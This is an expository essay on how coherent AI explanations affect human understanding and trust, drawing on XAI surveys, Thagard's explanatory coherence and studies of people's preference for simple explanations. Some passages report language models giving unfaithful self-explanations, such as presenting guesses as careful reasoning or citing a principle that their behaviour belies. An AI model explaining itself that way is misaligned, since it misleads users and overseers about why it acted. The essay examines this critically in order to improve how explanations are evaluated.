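# Coherence of AI explanations: its effects on human understanding and on trust in a system's reliability

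## What AI explanations are and four ways they can be coherent

An AI explanation is an account, in terms a person can follow, of how an AI system reasons, works or behaves. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) used roughly this definition in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, their review of more than 300 papers, and deliberately kept it broad enough to include both bar charts and paragraphs of English. Early systems were fairly easy to explain. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, ran on rules that people had written, so it could display the rules behind a diagnosis. A modern neural network instead has millions or billions of numerical settings, and the field of explainable AI exists because nobody can tell how the network reached a decision just by reading them.

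An explanation can be coherent in four ways. Its parts can be consistent with each other, and the whole can be consistent with what its reader already knows, with the system's other explanations, and with the system's later behaviour. People rely on coherence. Chacón Sartori (2026) notes in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that we usually take the ability to articulate why something works as evidence of understanding. But an explanation can be coherent in every way its reader can check and still misreport what the system did.

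### The main forms of explanation

Suppose Elena applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan. She earns €30,000 a year, owes €12,000 on other loans, missed two repayments in the past year and recently moved house. The bank's model rejects her application.

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Suppose the average applicant gets 60 points and approval requires 50. Elena's missed payments subtract 16 points, her debts 14 and her recent move 4, while her income adds 10, which leaves her with 36. SHAP and LIME are two common methods for producing such scores. SHAP averages the difference a feature makes over the possible combinations of the other features. LIME fits a small, simple model to the large model's outputs on inputs close to Elena's, and uses the small model's weights as the scores.

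A rule might be to refuse anyone who has missed two or more payments and has debts above a third of their yearly income. Some systems use the rule to make their decisions. In others, the rule comes from a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, so it is accurate only to the extent that the surrogate matches the complex model.

A counterfactual gives a change to the input that would have reversed the output. For example, Elena would have got the loan if she had missed no payments. But she can't undo a missed payment. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, therefore distinguishes "actionable recourse", which names a step the applicant can take, such as paying her debts down below €10,000. Counterfactuals suit the way people ask for explanations. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveys research from philosophy and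 psychology and concludes that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, here why the loan was refused rather than approved.

If the bank uses a language model, two more forms of explanation are available. A self-explanation is the model's written account of why it gave an answer: "Two missed payments in a year suggest that the applicant is already struggling with her debts." A chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before the answer: "Her income is adequate. Her debt is 40 per cent of her income, which is high but not enough on its own to refuse her. She has also missed two payments, so I should refuse."

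A model's reasoning text and the explanation it writes for users look alike but can differ. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) describes a mismatch in which the model guesses during its reasoning, then produces a self-explanation where the answer appears to follow from careful steps. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) compared how well models could defend each kind of text under challenge and found, unexpectedly, that the reasoning text held up better than the polished justification. This may be because user-facing prose tends to leave out failure modes and trade-offs, or because a model defending its reasoning could also see the justification, while a model defending the justification couldn't see the reasoning. Outsiders can't make this comparison for some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, because the provider encrypts the reasoning text.

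Tests of explanation quality have lagged behind the newer forms of explanation. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the literature's automatic tests into 41 groups. Of these groups, 25 apply to feature attributions, but the researchers found published support for applying only two to natural-language explanations, which laypeople find easiest to read.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

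An explanation in the strict sense describes why the system produced an output. A justification, according to Miller, gives reasons why a decision is good, without necessarily aiming to describe how the decision came about. "A bank should not lend to people who probably can't repay, and Elena's record puts her in that group" could be a sound justification even if the model had based its decision on something else.

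Górski argues that a borrower needs the justification more. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive entitles her to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its "logic", and a bank might try to meet that duty with a list of weights that doesn't help her understand the decision. People ask a judge for the facts, the relevant provisions and an argument that connects them, not for the neuron firings behind the ruling. This is persuasive for Elena, who wants to contest the refusal or reapply. But a justification is much less help to someone who has to find out whether the model penalises her postcode, since the bank could attach the same justification to a refusal caused by that penalty. Górski does leave the technical methods a role there, as tools for engineers looking for bugs and biases.

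Miller points out that when an explanation is meant to win trust, a less likely but more convincing cause may serve the explainer better than the true one. Self-explanations are hard to classify as explanations or justifications, because they are worded as explanations ("because...") but may have the content of a justification. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, suggest reading them as arguments for a human decision-maker to weigh, not as reports on the model's reasoning.

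### Four kinds of coherence

Internal coherence means that the statements within one explanation support and do not contradict each other. If the bank's letter lists Elena's heavy debts as a problem in one sentence and her light borrowing as a strength in the next, it lacks internal coherence, and she can tell from the letter alone.

Plausibility is the fit between an explanation and the prior knowledge of the explainee, the person who receives it. Suppose the bank writes to Elena that it refused her because she moved house in March and people who do so tend to default. The letter has internal coherence because its steps follow from one another, but any loan officer would find it bizarre. It might still be accurate, since a model that learns from flawed data picks up nonsensical patterns, and an accurate explanation of the model will include them. Plausibility also depends on the reader.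 In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, the technical vocabulary of a medical explanation convinces a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

Cross-case coherence means that explanations of different inputs, or from different times, do not contradict each other. Elena's neighbour Marek has also just moved, but he gets his loan. His letter lists the move as a point in his favour because it suggests a new job, while Elena's lists her move as a point against her. Each letter is plausible on its own. There may be a good reason for the difference (perhaps Marek really did move for work), so a contradiction between explanations is worth investigating but doesn't prove a fault.

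Coherence with behaviour means that the system acts on new inputs as its explanation implies. Elena's letter gives her missed payments as the reason for the refusal. The bank resubmits her application with a clean payment record and everything else unchanged, and the model refuses again. The letter fails this test, though it could still be coherent in all the other ways. Real models fail it too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving dilemma in which GPT-5.2 stayed on course, citing a principle against active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

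The four kinds of coherence differ in what is needed to check them. Checking cross-case coherence requires other people's explanations, and checking coherence with behaviour requires the ability to run the system again. Elena has only one letter, so she can check little more than whether it contradicts itself and whether it sounds right to her.

### How different authors use the word

Researchers do not agree on what "coherence" means. Nauta and colleagues list twelve qualities of a good explanation, the "Co-12", in which coherence means accordance with prior knowledge and beliefs, which is plausibility alone. They mention internal coherence but treat it as something different. They use "correctness" for whether the explanation is true to the model, and insist that researchers evaluate it separately from coherence. Two other qualities on the list concern cross-case coherence. "Consistency"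 means that identical inputs should get identical explanations, and "continuity" means that similar inputs should get similar ones. Dembinsky and colleagues keep the idea of fit with human expectations but call it plausibility.

In *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, a 2025 workshop paper, Dix, Turchi and colleagues use a different classification. They distinguish consistency within a response from consistency between responses, and remark that people tend to call the first "coherence" and the second "consistency". The second category includes both coherence with behaviour and cross-case coherence, as two of their examples show. In one, a man praises a Fiat 500 for being small and later wants a Humvee, so his choice clashes with his earlier reason. In the other, he likes a blue Fiat because it is small and a blue Mini because it is blue, so his reasons differ even though his choices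 agree.

Chacón Sartori calls an explanation coherent if its inferences are consistent with each other, which anyone can assess without looking at the outside world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) combines two of the kinds of coherence by defining a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct.

Two studies can therefore both report an effect of "coherence" even though they manipulated quite different things. In the sample that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 73 papers that introduced a new explanation method quantified only one of the twelve qualities. That quality was often coherence, in the sense of agreement with what people expected to see.

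### Coherence without faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. It is called "correctness" in the Co-12 and "fidelity" by Dembinsky and colleagues. It doesn't depend on whether the output is right, so a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation.

The table below crosses faithfulness with coherence, taking coherence in the limited sense that Elena can check, internal coherence plus plausibility.

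| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | The letter cites missed payments and heavy debts, and these did lower her score. | The letter cites missed payments and heavy debts, but the model went by her postcode. |
| **Not coherent** | The letter cites the month in which she moved. The reason is absurd, and the model did use it. | The letter blames heavy debts and then praises her for having few. The model went by her postcode. |

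The two letters in the top row have identical wording, so Elena can't tell from the text which one she has received. The bottom left cell presents a separate problem, because a reader who judges letters by plausibility will reject the only one that exposes a defective model.

With feature attributions, it is often unclear whether the model or the explanation is flawed. When a heatmap (a picture that highlights the regions that influenced an image classifier) looks odd, either the classifier or the explanation method may have gone wrong, and the viewer can't tell which from the picture alone. Dembinsky and colleagues set out the four combinations of sound or flawed model with sound or flawed explanation, and find that visual plausibility leads a viewer to the right conclusion in only one. A sensible-looking heatmap can be just as misleading as an odd one. Nauta and colleagues cite work in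 which some heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that only traces outlines, and a viewer could mistake an outline of the right object for a good reason for the classification.

Self-explanations can be coherent without being faithful for a further reason. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process went. Developers also optimise these models for coherent and helpful text, with no comparable pressure towards faithfulness. However, Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations do contain real information about how a model will behave.

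Coherence with behaviour comes closest to faithfulness, since a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. But an unfaithful explanation can also predict behaviour. If nearly everyone in Elena's postcode has missed payments, an explanation that cites missed payments will predict the model's refusals very well even though it gives the wrong cause.

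An explanation can also be wrong about the world, rather than about the model. Chacón Sartori had language models tune software in two engineering domains and explain their choices. The explanations were coherent in both domains. In the domain that gave the models little information about causes, their actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In the other, where the causes were easier to observe, their explanations were right more often than their actions succeeded, by 30 points.

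### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is the belief that a system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the system's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as a broad impression and reliance as something that varies case by case. A loan officer might give the bank's model the highest rating on a questionnaire and still overrule its decision on Elena, or might dislike the model and accept its refusals without checking them. Overreliance is acting on a wrong output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that overreliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling, and is typically unintentional. People can also come to trust a system because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice, and a plausible explanation is one that agrees with what they already thought.

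Reliability, unlike trust and reliance, is a property of the system. It is how consistently the system gives correct outputs under the conditions of its use. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and offers one from engineering, the capability to deliver required performance over a set period under specified conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which means limited harm when failures occur. They treat all four as separate from average accuracy. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

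To measure how consistent outcomes are, they run each task several times, take the share of successful runs p, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over tasks. A system that always fails a task scores 1 on it, the same as one that always succeeds, so accuracy needs separate treatment. Success in nine runs out of ten gives 0.64, and success in half of them gives 0. If Elena's file went through the bank's model ten times and came back with five refusals and five approvals, the model would score 0 on her case, but each refusal could still come with a coherent and even faithful letter.

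## How people judge whether an explanation fits together

Elena can judge the bank's letter only by its internal coherence and its plausibility. In *Explanatory coherence*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (1989) set out to describe how people make this kind of judgement when they choose between rival hypotheses. He was interested in science, not AI, and applied his theory to Lavoisier's argument for oxygen and Darwin's argument for evolution, as well as some legal cases. He also wrote a computer program based on the theory, ECHO, so researchers can calculate which explanation the theory favours and compare the answer with what people choose.

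### Thagard's theory

In Thagard's theory, two propositions cohere if they hold together and "incohere" if they resist holding together. Seven principles determine which pairs cohere and which incohere. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) gives this revised list, which adds the principle of Competition to the original theory.

1. Symmetry: if P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P, and likewise for incoherence.
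2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
3. Analogy: if similar hypotheses explain similar facts, the two hypotheses cohere, and so do the two facts.
4. Data priority: a report of an observation has some acceptability of its own, although people can still reject it.
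5. Contradiction: propositions that contradict each other incohere.
6. Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together.
7. Acceptability: whether to accept a proposition depends on how well it coheres with all the others. A hypothesis that explains only a little of the relevant evidence becomes less acceptable if much of the rest has no explanation.

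Internal coherence and plausibility both follow from the same principles. A contradiction counts against a letter whether it is between two of its sentences or between the letter and something the reader already believed.

The principles produce a set of links, and the reader then has to decide which propositions to accept. Eliasmith and Thagard (1997), in *Waves, Particles, and Explanatory Coherence*, treat this as a problem of sorting propositions into accepted and rejected. A support link is satisfied if its two propositions are both accepted or both rejected, and a conflict link is satisfied if one is accepted and the other rejected. Every link has a weight, and the coherence of a sorting is the total weight of the links it satisfies. The best sorting has the highest total.

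With n propositions there are 2ⁿ ways to sort them, which soon becomes too many to check, so ECHO looks for a good sorting by a quicker method. It represents each proposition as a unit with an activation between −1 (full rejection) and 1 (full acceptance). Every unit starts at 0, apart from a special evidence unit that stays at 1 and has a support link to each observation. Support links have a default weight of 0.04 and conflict links −0.06. On each cycle, ECHO updates all the units at once:

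- if n > 0, new a = a(1 − θ) + n(1 − a)
- otherwise, new a = a(1 − θ) + n(a + 1)

Here a is the unit's current activation. The decay θ, normally 0.05, pulls a back towards 0 on every cycle. The net input n is the sum of each neighbour's activation multiplied by the weight of its link to the unit. Positive input raises a in proportion to its distance from 1, and negative input lowers a in proportion to its distance from −1. The cycles continue until the activations stop changing. This isn't guaranteed to happen, but Thagard found in repeated runs that it does if support links are weak enough relative to conflict links.

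Eliasmith and Thagard ran ECHO on the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light is a wave or a stream of particles, and the wave theory won. It had more links because it explained many observations that the particle theory couldn't, and it usually needed only one hypothesis to explain each. The particle theory often needed extra assumptions, and when an explanation uses two hypotheses instead of one, ECHO halves the weight of its links from 0.04 to 0.02. ECHO therefore favors both breadth and simplicity without a separate rule for either.

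### A flagged scan

Suppose a hospital has a model that flags chest X-rays for pneumonia, and a radiologist wants to know why it flagged a particular scan. Call the flag E1. One hypothesis, H1, is that the model detected an opacity, a pale patch in the lung. The other, H2, is that it detected a marker that one hospital's technicians put in the corner of their X-rays. The marker would help the model predict pneumonia if that hospital had sicker patients. Suppose H2 is true.

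To keep the arithmetic easy, let each satisfied support link and each accepted observation or background fact count 1, and let the conflict between H1 and H2 count 3. The radiologist accepts all the observations and background facts, so she only has to choose between the hypotheses. If she accepts H1 and rejects H2, she gets 1 for E1, 1 for the link between H1 and E1, and 3 for the conflict, for a total of 5. Accepting H2 and rejecting H1 also gives 5.

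Then she remembers that doctors look for opacity when they diagnose pneumonia. This supports H1, because a model trained on doctors' diagnoses could easily have learned to do the same. Accepting the fact adds 1 to both scores, but its link to H1 adds another 1 only if she accepts H1. So H1 now leads 7 to 6, although she has learned nothing new about the model.

Next, a colleague covers the marker and runs the scan again, and the model no longer flags it. Only H2 explains this result, so the scores become 8 to 8. Finally, the colleague pastes the marker onto a healthy patient's scan, and the model flags that scan too, which puts H2 ahead for the first time.

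| What the radiologist accepts | Score for H1 | Score for H2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model flagged the scan | 5 | 5 |
| Doctors look for opacity | 7 | 6 |
| Covering the marker removes the flag | 8 | 8 |
| Adding the marker to a healthy scan produces a flag | 9 | 10 |

Without the fact about doctors, H2 would have outscored H1 by 7 to 6 after the first test. In general, if k background facts support H1 in this way, it takes k + 1 marker tests to overturn it. A radiologist knows many facts about opacity and probably none about corner markers, so her expertise can make the false explanation harder to overturn. The model's written statement that it saw an opacity would give H1 another link, unless she considers that a language model trained on doctors' reports might write this regardless of what it had used.

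She could also protect H1 by doubting the tests. Thagard's theory allows people to reject an observation, and if she rejects both H2 and a test result, she satisfies the link between them. Suppose she doesn't quite trust her colleague's method, so an accepted test result counts only half a point. After two tests, she can dismiss both results and keep H1 with a score of 9, which ties with H2, so it takes a third test to change her mind.

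The weight of 3 on the conflict reflects the assumption that the model used either the opacity or the marker but not both. If the weight were only 1, accepting both hypotheses would be the best choice after the first marker test, by 7 to 6. This might well be right for a real classifier, which can combine many cues. Thagard similarly allows that a patient may have two diseases at once, but by default he treats rival explanations as competitors.

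In ECHO, H1 gains its advantage over H2 gradually. At the stage where the radiologist knows only about the flag and what doctors look for, with the default weights, the activation of both facts rises to 0.04 on the first cycle. On the second, H1 receives 0.04 × 0.04 from each fact, or 0.0032 in total, while H2 receives 0.0016 from the flag alone. From the third cycle onwards, H1 suppresses H2 more strongly than H2 suppresses H1.

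### Experiments on simplicity and breadth

Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993) tested whether people's judgements follow Thagard's principles. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) describes one of their tasks. Participants read that a woman called Cheryl had felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. They judged a simple explanation, that she was pregnant, and a complex one, that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. They rated the simple explanation higher, whether asked how good or how probable it was.

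Van Overwalle, in *Causal Explanation as Constraint Satisfaction*, summarises the results of the whole series. Participants preferred explanations that covered more of the evidence, made fewer assumptions, and were themselves explained by something further. The strength of an explanation also depended on what alternatives were available. ECHO reproduced the participants' ratings closely. The radiologist who favours H1 because of what doctors do shows the preference for explanations that are themselves explained.

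But the Cheryl task can't show that people value simplicity for its own sake, because the complex explanation was also less probable, since it needed three things to happen together. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked participants how likely each separate cause was, and Lombrozo points out that in every scenario the product of the three probabilities was lower than the probability of the single cause.

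Lombrozo ran four experiments that separated simplicity from probability. Participants played doctor to an alien called Treda, who had sore "minttels" and purple spots, and chose the most satisfying explanation for these symptoms. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, while Morad's disease causes only the soreness and a Humel infection causes only the spots. In the first experiment, which had 48 participants, 96 per cent of those who saw this version chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. Another group chose between two single diseases, and 92 per cent chose the more common one.

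In the second experiment, 144 participants also learned how common each disease was among the planet's 750 aliens. In the most extreme condition, 50 aliens had Tritchet's, 610 had Morad's and 620 had a Humel infection. If the diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both Morad's and a Humel infection, so the two-disease explanation is about ten times as probable as the simple explanation, Tritchet's. Still, 39 per cent of participants chose the simple explanation. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, since 69 per cent of all participants could solve a similar probability sum, and those who could were hardly more likely to choose the two-disease explanation.

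Participants did take the frequencies into account. The share who chose the simple explanation fell as that explanation became less probable, at about the rate Bayes' theorem predicts for someone who started out believing it was four times as likely as the complex one. For example, when the complex explanation was twice as probable, starting odds of 4 to 1 for the simple one become 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, which matches the 67 per cent of participants who chose it. This comparison treats the share of a group that picks an answer as one person's degree of belief, so it describes the group better than it describes any individual.

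The third experiment is the most worrying for AI explanations. Instead of reading numbers, 108 participants watched aliens appear on a screen, some of them with a positive test for a disease, and then estimated how common each disease was. Diseases like Tritchet's, which cause both symptoms, affected about 7 per cent of the aliens. When the complex explanation was twice as probable, participants who had chosen the simple one estimated 19 per cent on average, and those who had chosen the complex one estimated 8 per cent. When it was ten times as probable, the estimates were 29 and 10 per cent, though this difference was not statistically significant on its own. Lombrozo argues that the choice of explanation distorted the estimates, rather than the reverse, because participants overestimated only when the simple explanation was unlikely. If so, someone who accepts a simple explanation of a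 model may later misremember how often the model behaves that way.

In the fourth experiment, with 48 participants, Lombrozo reduced the preference for the simple explanation by telling one group how many aliens had each pair of diseases, so they no longer had to work it out. Only 17 per cent of this group chose the simple explanation, compared with 61 per cent at the same odds in the second experiment. Asking another group for the most "likely" explanation instead of the most "satisfying" one made much less difference, with 46 per cent still choosing the simple one. People seem to rely on simplicity when they lack clear probabilities, and readers of AI explanations are almost never told how often the model relies on each combination of causes.

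People's preference for simple explanations depends on the causal structure of the case. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults. The preference was strongest when people chose between one cause and two to explain two separate effects, as in the alien experiments. It was modest when they chose between one cause and two jointly sufficient causes of a single effect, and under a third causal structure they preferred the complex explanation.

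Thagard's theory favours the hypothesis that explains more observations, but it doesn't settle how to treat effects that nobody has checked for. Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, told participants that one spell causes lumps and spots, while another causes lumps, spots and bumps. Daryl has lumps, and nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps. Thirty participants chose the narrower spell as the more satisfying explanation on 72 per cent of such problems and the broader one on 7 per cent. In a follow-up, the researchers stated that both spells always caused their effects and were equally common, so each was equally likely to have caused the lumps. Participants still chose the narrower one 80 per cent of the time.

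This bias is a problem for anyone checking an AI explanation. Suppose one explanation of the flagged scan has implications only for that scan, while another also implies how the model will treat a hundred others. The second gives the radiologist far more to test. If the bias carries over from explanations of spells to explanations of software, she will tend to find the second explanation less satisfying until someone has run those tests.

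ECHO leaves out part of how people find causes. Van Overwalle objects that it doesn't account for covariation (how often a cause and an effect occur together) or learn from experience. Someone has to specify what explains what and how strongly. A radiologist who watched the AI model for a month might notice that flags and markers occur together before forming any hypothesis about them, and ECHO can't represent this.

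### Coherence between sentences

Thagard's theory starts from propositions that somebody has already linked together, so applying it to ordinary text requires a test that works on sentences. Kotonya and Toni (2020) proposed three such tests in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*. They had collected 11,832 health claims, with journalists' explanations of why each was true, false, unproven or a mixture, and had trained models to write such explanations.

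- Strong global coherence: every sentence of the explanation entails the claim.
- Weak global coherence: no sentence of the explanation entails that the claim is false.
- Local coherence: no two sentences of the explanation contradict each other.

The global properties concern how well the explanation fits the claim. For false claims, Kotonya and Toni adjust the scoring so that an explanation doesn't automatically fail for contradicting the claim. Local coherence is a minimal form of internal coherence.

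Five people judged 25 of the journalists' explanations. They found strong global coherence in 77 per cent, weak global coherence in 98 per cent and local coherence in only 66 per cent. Local coherence may be hard to achieve for some claims. For example, one claim in the collection is that expired pancake mix is dangerously toxic. The journalists answered that mouldy mix can cause life-threatening allergic reactions, but that mix past its date is not inherently dangerous to most people. A good explanation of a half-true claim has to include some sentences that support the claim and some that count against it. The judges also often disagreed with each other, so the percentages are rough.

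Kotonya and Toni then had language models check the same properties by deciding, for each pair of sentences, whether one entailed or contradicted the other. On the journalists' explanations, these checks gave 52 to 55 per cent for local coherence and 76 to 88 per cent for weak global coherence, not far from the human judgements. For strong global coherence, they gave only 1 to 9 per cent, compared with 77 per cent from people. Human readers apparently count a sentence as support if it makes the claim more plausible, whereas strict entailment requires the sentence to establish the claim by itself.

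Local coherence is much weaker than coherence in Thagard's sense, because it requires only the absence of contradiction. The unrelated sentences "The scan shows an opacity" and "The hospital has 400 beds" pass the test. Because the test compares sentences in pairs, it can also miss contradictions among three sentences, such as "The model uses only the lung area. The marker lies outside the lung area. The model uses the marker." Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. Thagard's basic theory also links propositions in pairs and so has the same limitation, though he reports ways to convert larger conflicts into pairs.

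None of the three properties measures faithfulness. In Kotonya and Toni's system, one model decided whether a claim was true and a separate model wrote the explanation by summarising the article about it. The explanation could have all three properties without containing any information about how the first model reached its verdict.

### Does coherence make an explanation more likely to be true?

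Agreement between independent sources is strong evidence. Suppose the radiologist thinks there is an even chance that the model relied on the opacity. She then reads a statement that is three times as likely to appear if the model relied on it as if it didn't. Bayes' theorem multiplies her odds by this likelihood ratio, raising them from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A second statement with the same ratio, from an independent source, raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90.

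But suppose the first statement is "I flagged the scan because of an opacity in the left lung" and the second is "My decision depended on something in the left lung." The second follows from the first, so it adds no information. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 0.75. The explanation is longer, and its parts support each other, but it is no better as evidence.

The same model writes every sentence of an explanation, using the earlier ones as input. Once it has mentioned an opacity, its next sentence will probably be consistent with one, whether or not the opacity influenced the flag. Most later sentences fall between the two extremes. If the second statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 given the first, the probability rises to 0.82.

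People often fail to make this discount, and added detail can even raise their estimates. Lombrozo cites an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1983) that asked people how likely the United States was to break off relations with the Soviet Union. People gave a higher probability when the question added that the break would follow a Soviet invasion of Poland. The invasion makes a better story, but a break after an invasion can't be more probable than a break for any reason.

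Philosophers have argued for decades over whether coherence alone can make a story probable. C. I. Lewis (1946) imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He thought their agreement could make the story highly probable, provided each witness had at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour (1985) replied that they needed none, because enough agreement among truly independent witnesses leaves the truth of the story as the only available explanation.

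Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that BonJour's claim fails in probability theory, generalising an earlier argument by Michael Huemer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sketches the proof. Let A be the story, and E1 and E2 the two witnesses' reports of it. Assume that neither report alone changes the probability of A, so P(A | E1) = P(A) and P(A | E2) = P(A). Assume also that the reports are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether A is true, learning of one report doesn't change the probability of the other. Then P(A | E1, E2) = P(A), because each report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the product of the two ratios is also 1. The same holds for any number of such reports.

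Even when witnesses have some credibility, the more coherent of two sets of statements is not always more likely to be true. Olsson, and separately Bovens and Hartmann, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee this, even if the sources are independent and equally credible. For example, one measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If two witnesses both report A, this comes to 1/P(A), so agreement on an unlikely story counts as more coherent. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, a story with a prior probability of 0.5 has a coherence of 2 and ends up with a probability of 0.90. A story with a prior of 0.1 has a coherence of 10 but ends up at only 0.50, because it was less likely to begin with.

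Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, replies that these results depend on the use of probability theory, and that ECHO's way of scoring coherence supports BonJour. With a single witness, the hypotheses "she is truthful" and "she is misleading" explain her report equally well and score 2 each. With two witnesses, a hypothesis must explain each report, their agreement, and the fact that nobody saw the witnesses in contact. Poston compares the hypothesis that both are truthful and independent with the hypothesis that both are misleading and have colluded. The truthful hypothesis scores highest, with 12, so two reports together favour the truth even though one alone does not. Poston attributes the difference to Olsson's proof holding each witness's credibility fixed at zero, whereas in real life the witnesses' agreement is itself a reason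 to think them credible.

However, the hypothesis that the witnesses colluded scores 11 on the same count, and the one-point difference between the two hypotheses comes entirely from the fact that nobody saw the witnesses in contact. An AI explanation has no counterpart to this fact. If we replace it with the fact that a single author wrote both statements, which a common source explains and independence doesn't, the result reverses to 12 for misleading and 11 for truthful. This comparison is slightly unfair, because an honest single author would also produce statements that agree. If we add that possibility to the network, honest and misleading authors tie at 12. So even on the scoring method most favorable to coherence, agreement between a model's sentences gives no reason to believe them.

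In an example from Poston, two witnesses each flip a coin to decide whether to report an event, and both report it. Their agreement is no evidence that the event happened. Poston's model gets this right, but only because he leaves out the hypothesis that the witnesses are truthful, so the coherence score depends on which hypotheses someone includes. When an AI explains its own decision, it is unclear whether the hypothesis that it is truthful should be included, because the process that wrote the explanation may have had no access to the process that made the decision.

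Coherence can be a useful guide to whether an explanation is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, by almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set of statements was more probable in most cases. Incoherence is often more useful. If the model writes that it relied only on the lungs and then that it relied on the corner marker, at least one of the statements is false, and the radiologist can know this without testing the model.

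## How an explanation helps a person grasp part of a system

Suppose the radiologist learns for certain that the model flagged a scan because of an opacity. She still may not know whether it would flag a fainter opacity, or the same one in a child's lung. She knows a fact about the model but doesn't understand much about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, just by looking, but understanding involves seeing how things connect.

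The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separates understanding why something happened, such as why a house burnt down, from understanding a whole subject matter. Most AI explanations concern a single output, and nobody understands the whole of a large neural network. Between these extremes, a person can grasp part of a system, which means seeing how some of its inputs, internal states and outputs depend on each other well enough to work out what would happen if one of them changed.

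### Seeing connections and being able to use them

The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig holds that to understand something is to grasp the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. He likens these connections to the coherence that some philosophers think justifies beliefs. Similarly, Catherine Elgin holds in *Models in Scientific Understanding* that a person who understands a topic endorses a connected network of commitments that has a basis in fact, responds to evidence and supports non-trivial inferences.

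Kvanvig thinks that what a person understands has to be true, while Elgin allows "felicitous falsehoods", such as the idealised models physicists use to bring out patterns in fluid flow. On Elgin's view, a surrogate rule that matches most but not all of the bank's decisions could give a loan officer real understanding, provided it reflects the facts closely enough. If the explanation in Elena's letter does not, she could learn nothing about the model from it, however coherent it is.

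Philosophers also disagree about whether a person can gain understanding by luck. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error in a history book into a truth. He thinks this reader understands the history. Duncan Pritchard disagrees, because he thinks understanding has to come from a reliable source. A language model with no access to how it reached its answer might likewise name the right cause by luck when it explains itself. Its reader would then understand why the model gave that answer according to Kvanvig, but not according to Pritchard. Pritchard's view seems more useful to anyone who will read many such explanations, since later ones may be wrong.

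Other philosophers look at what understanding lets people do. For example, car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) build a working definition on this idea. They describe six groups of abilities, using the example of a system that ranks job applicants.

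- Recognising: the hiring manager can tell from the output that April ranks tenth.
- Assessing: April can judge whether her rejection was inappropriate, for example because it depended on her gender.
- Predicting: a careers consultant can anticipate how the system will rank April before she applies.
- Intervening: April can change her application to improve her rank, or a developer can change the system to make it fairer.
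- Explaining: the manager can tell April which features of her application lowered her rank. A complete explanation would cover every component and how they interact.
- Designing: a developer can specify from scratch how a system would meet given standards of accuracy and fairness. Training a neural network doesn't count, because the developer doesn't specify how it works.

Abilities later in the list tend to be more demanding, but a person can have a later one without an earlier one. For example, someone might be able to explain how the system ranked April but not know enough about the job to judge whether the ranking was sensible.

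People can appear to have these abilities without understanding anything, by parroting an explanation or guessing an output correctly. Speith and colleagues argue that this calls for better tests. A researcher can ask people to put the explanation in their own words, or to predict the output for a range of altered inputs. Speith and colleagues also rule out self-reports, since a person can feel that she understands without being able to do anything new.

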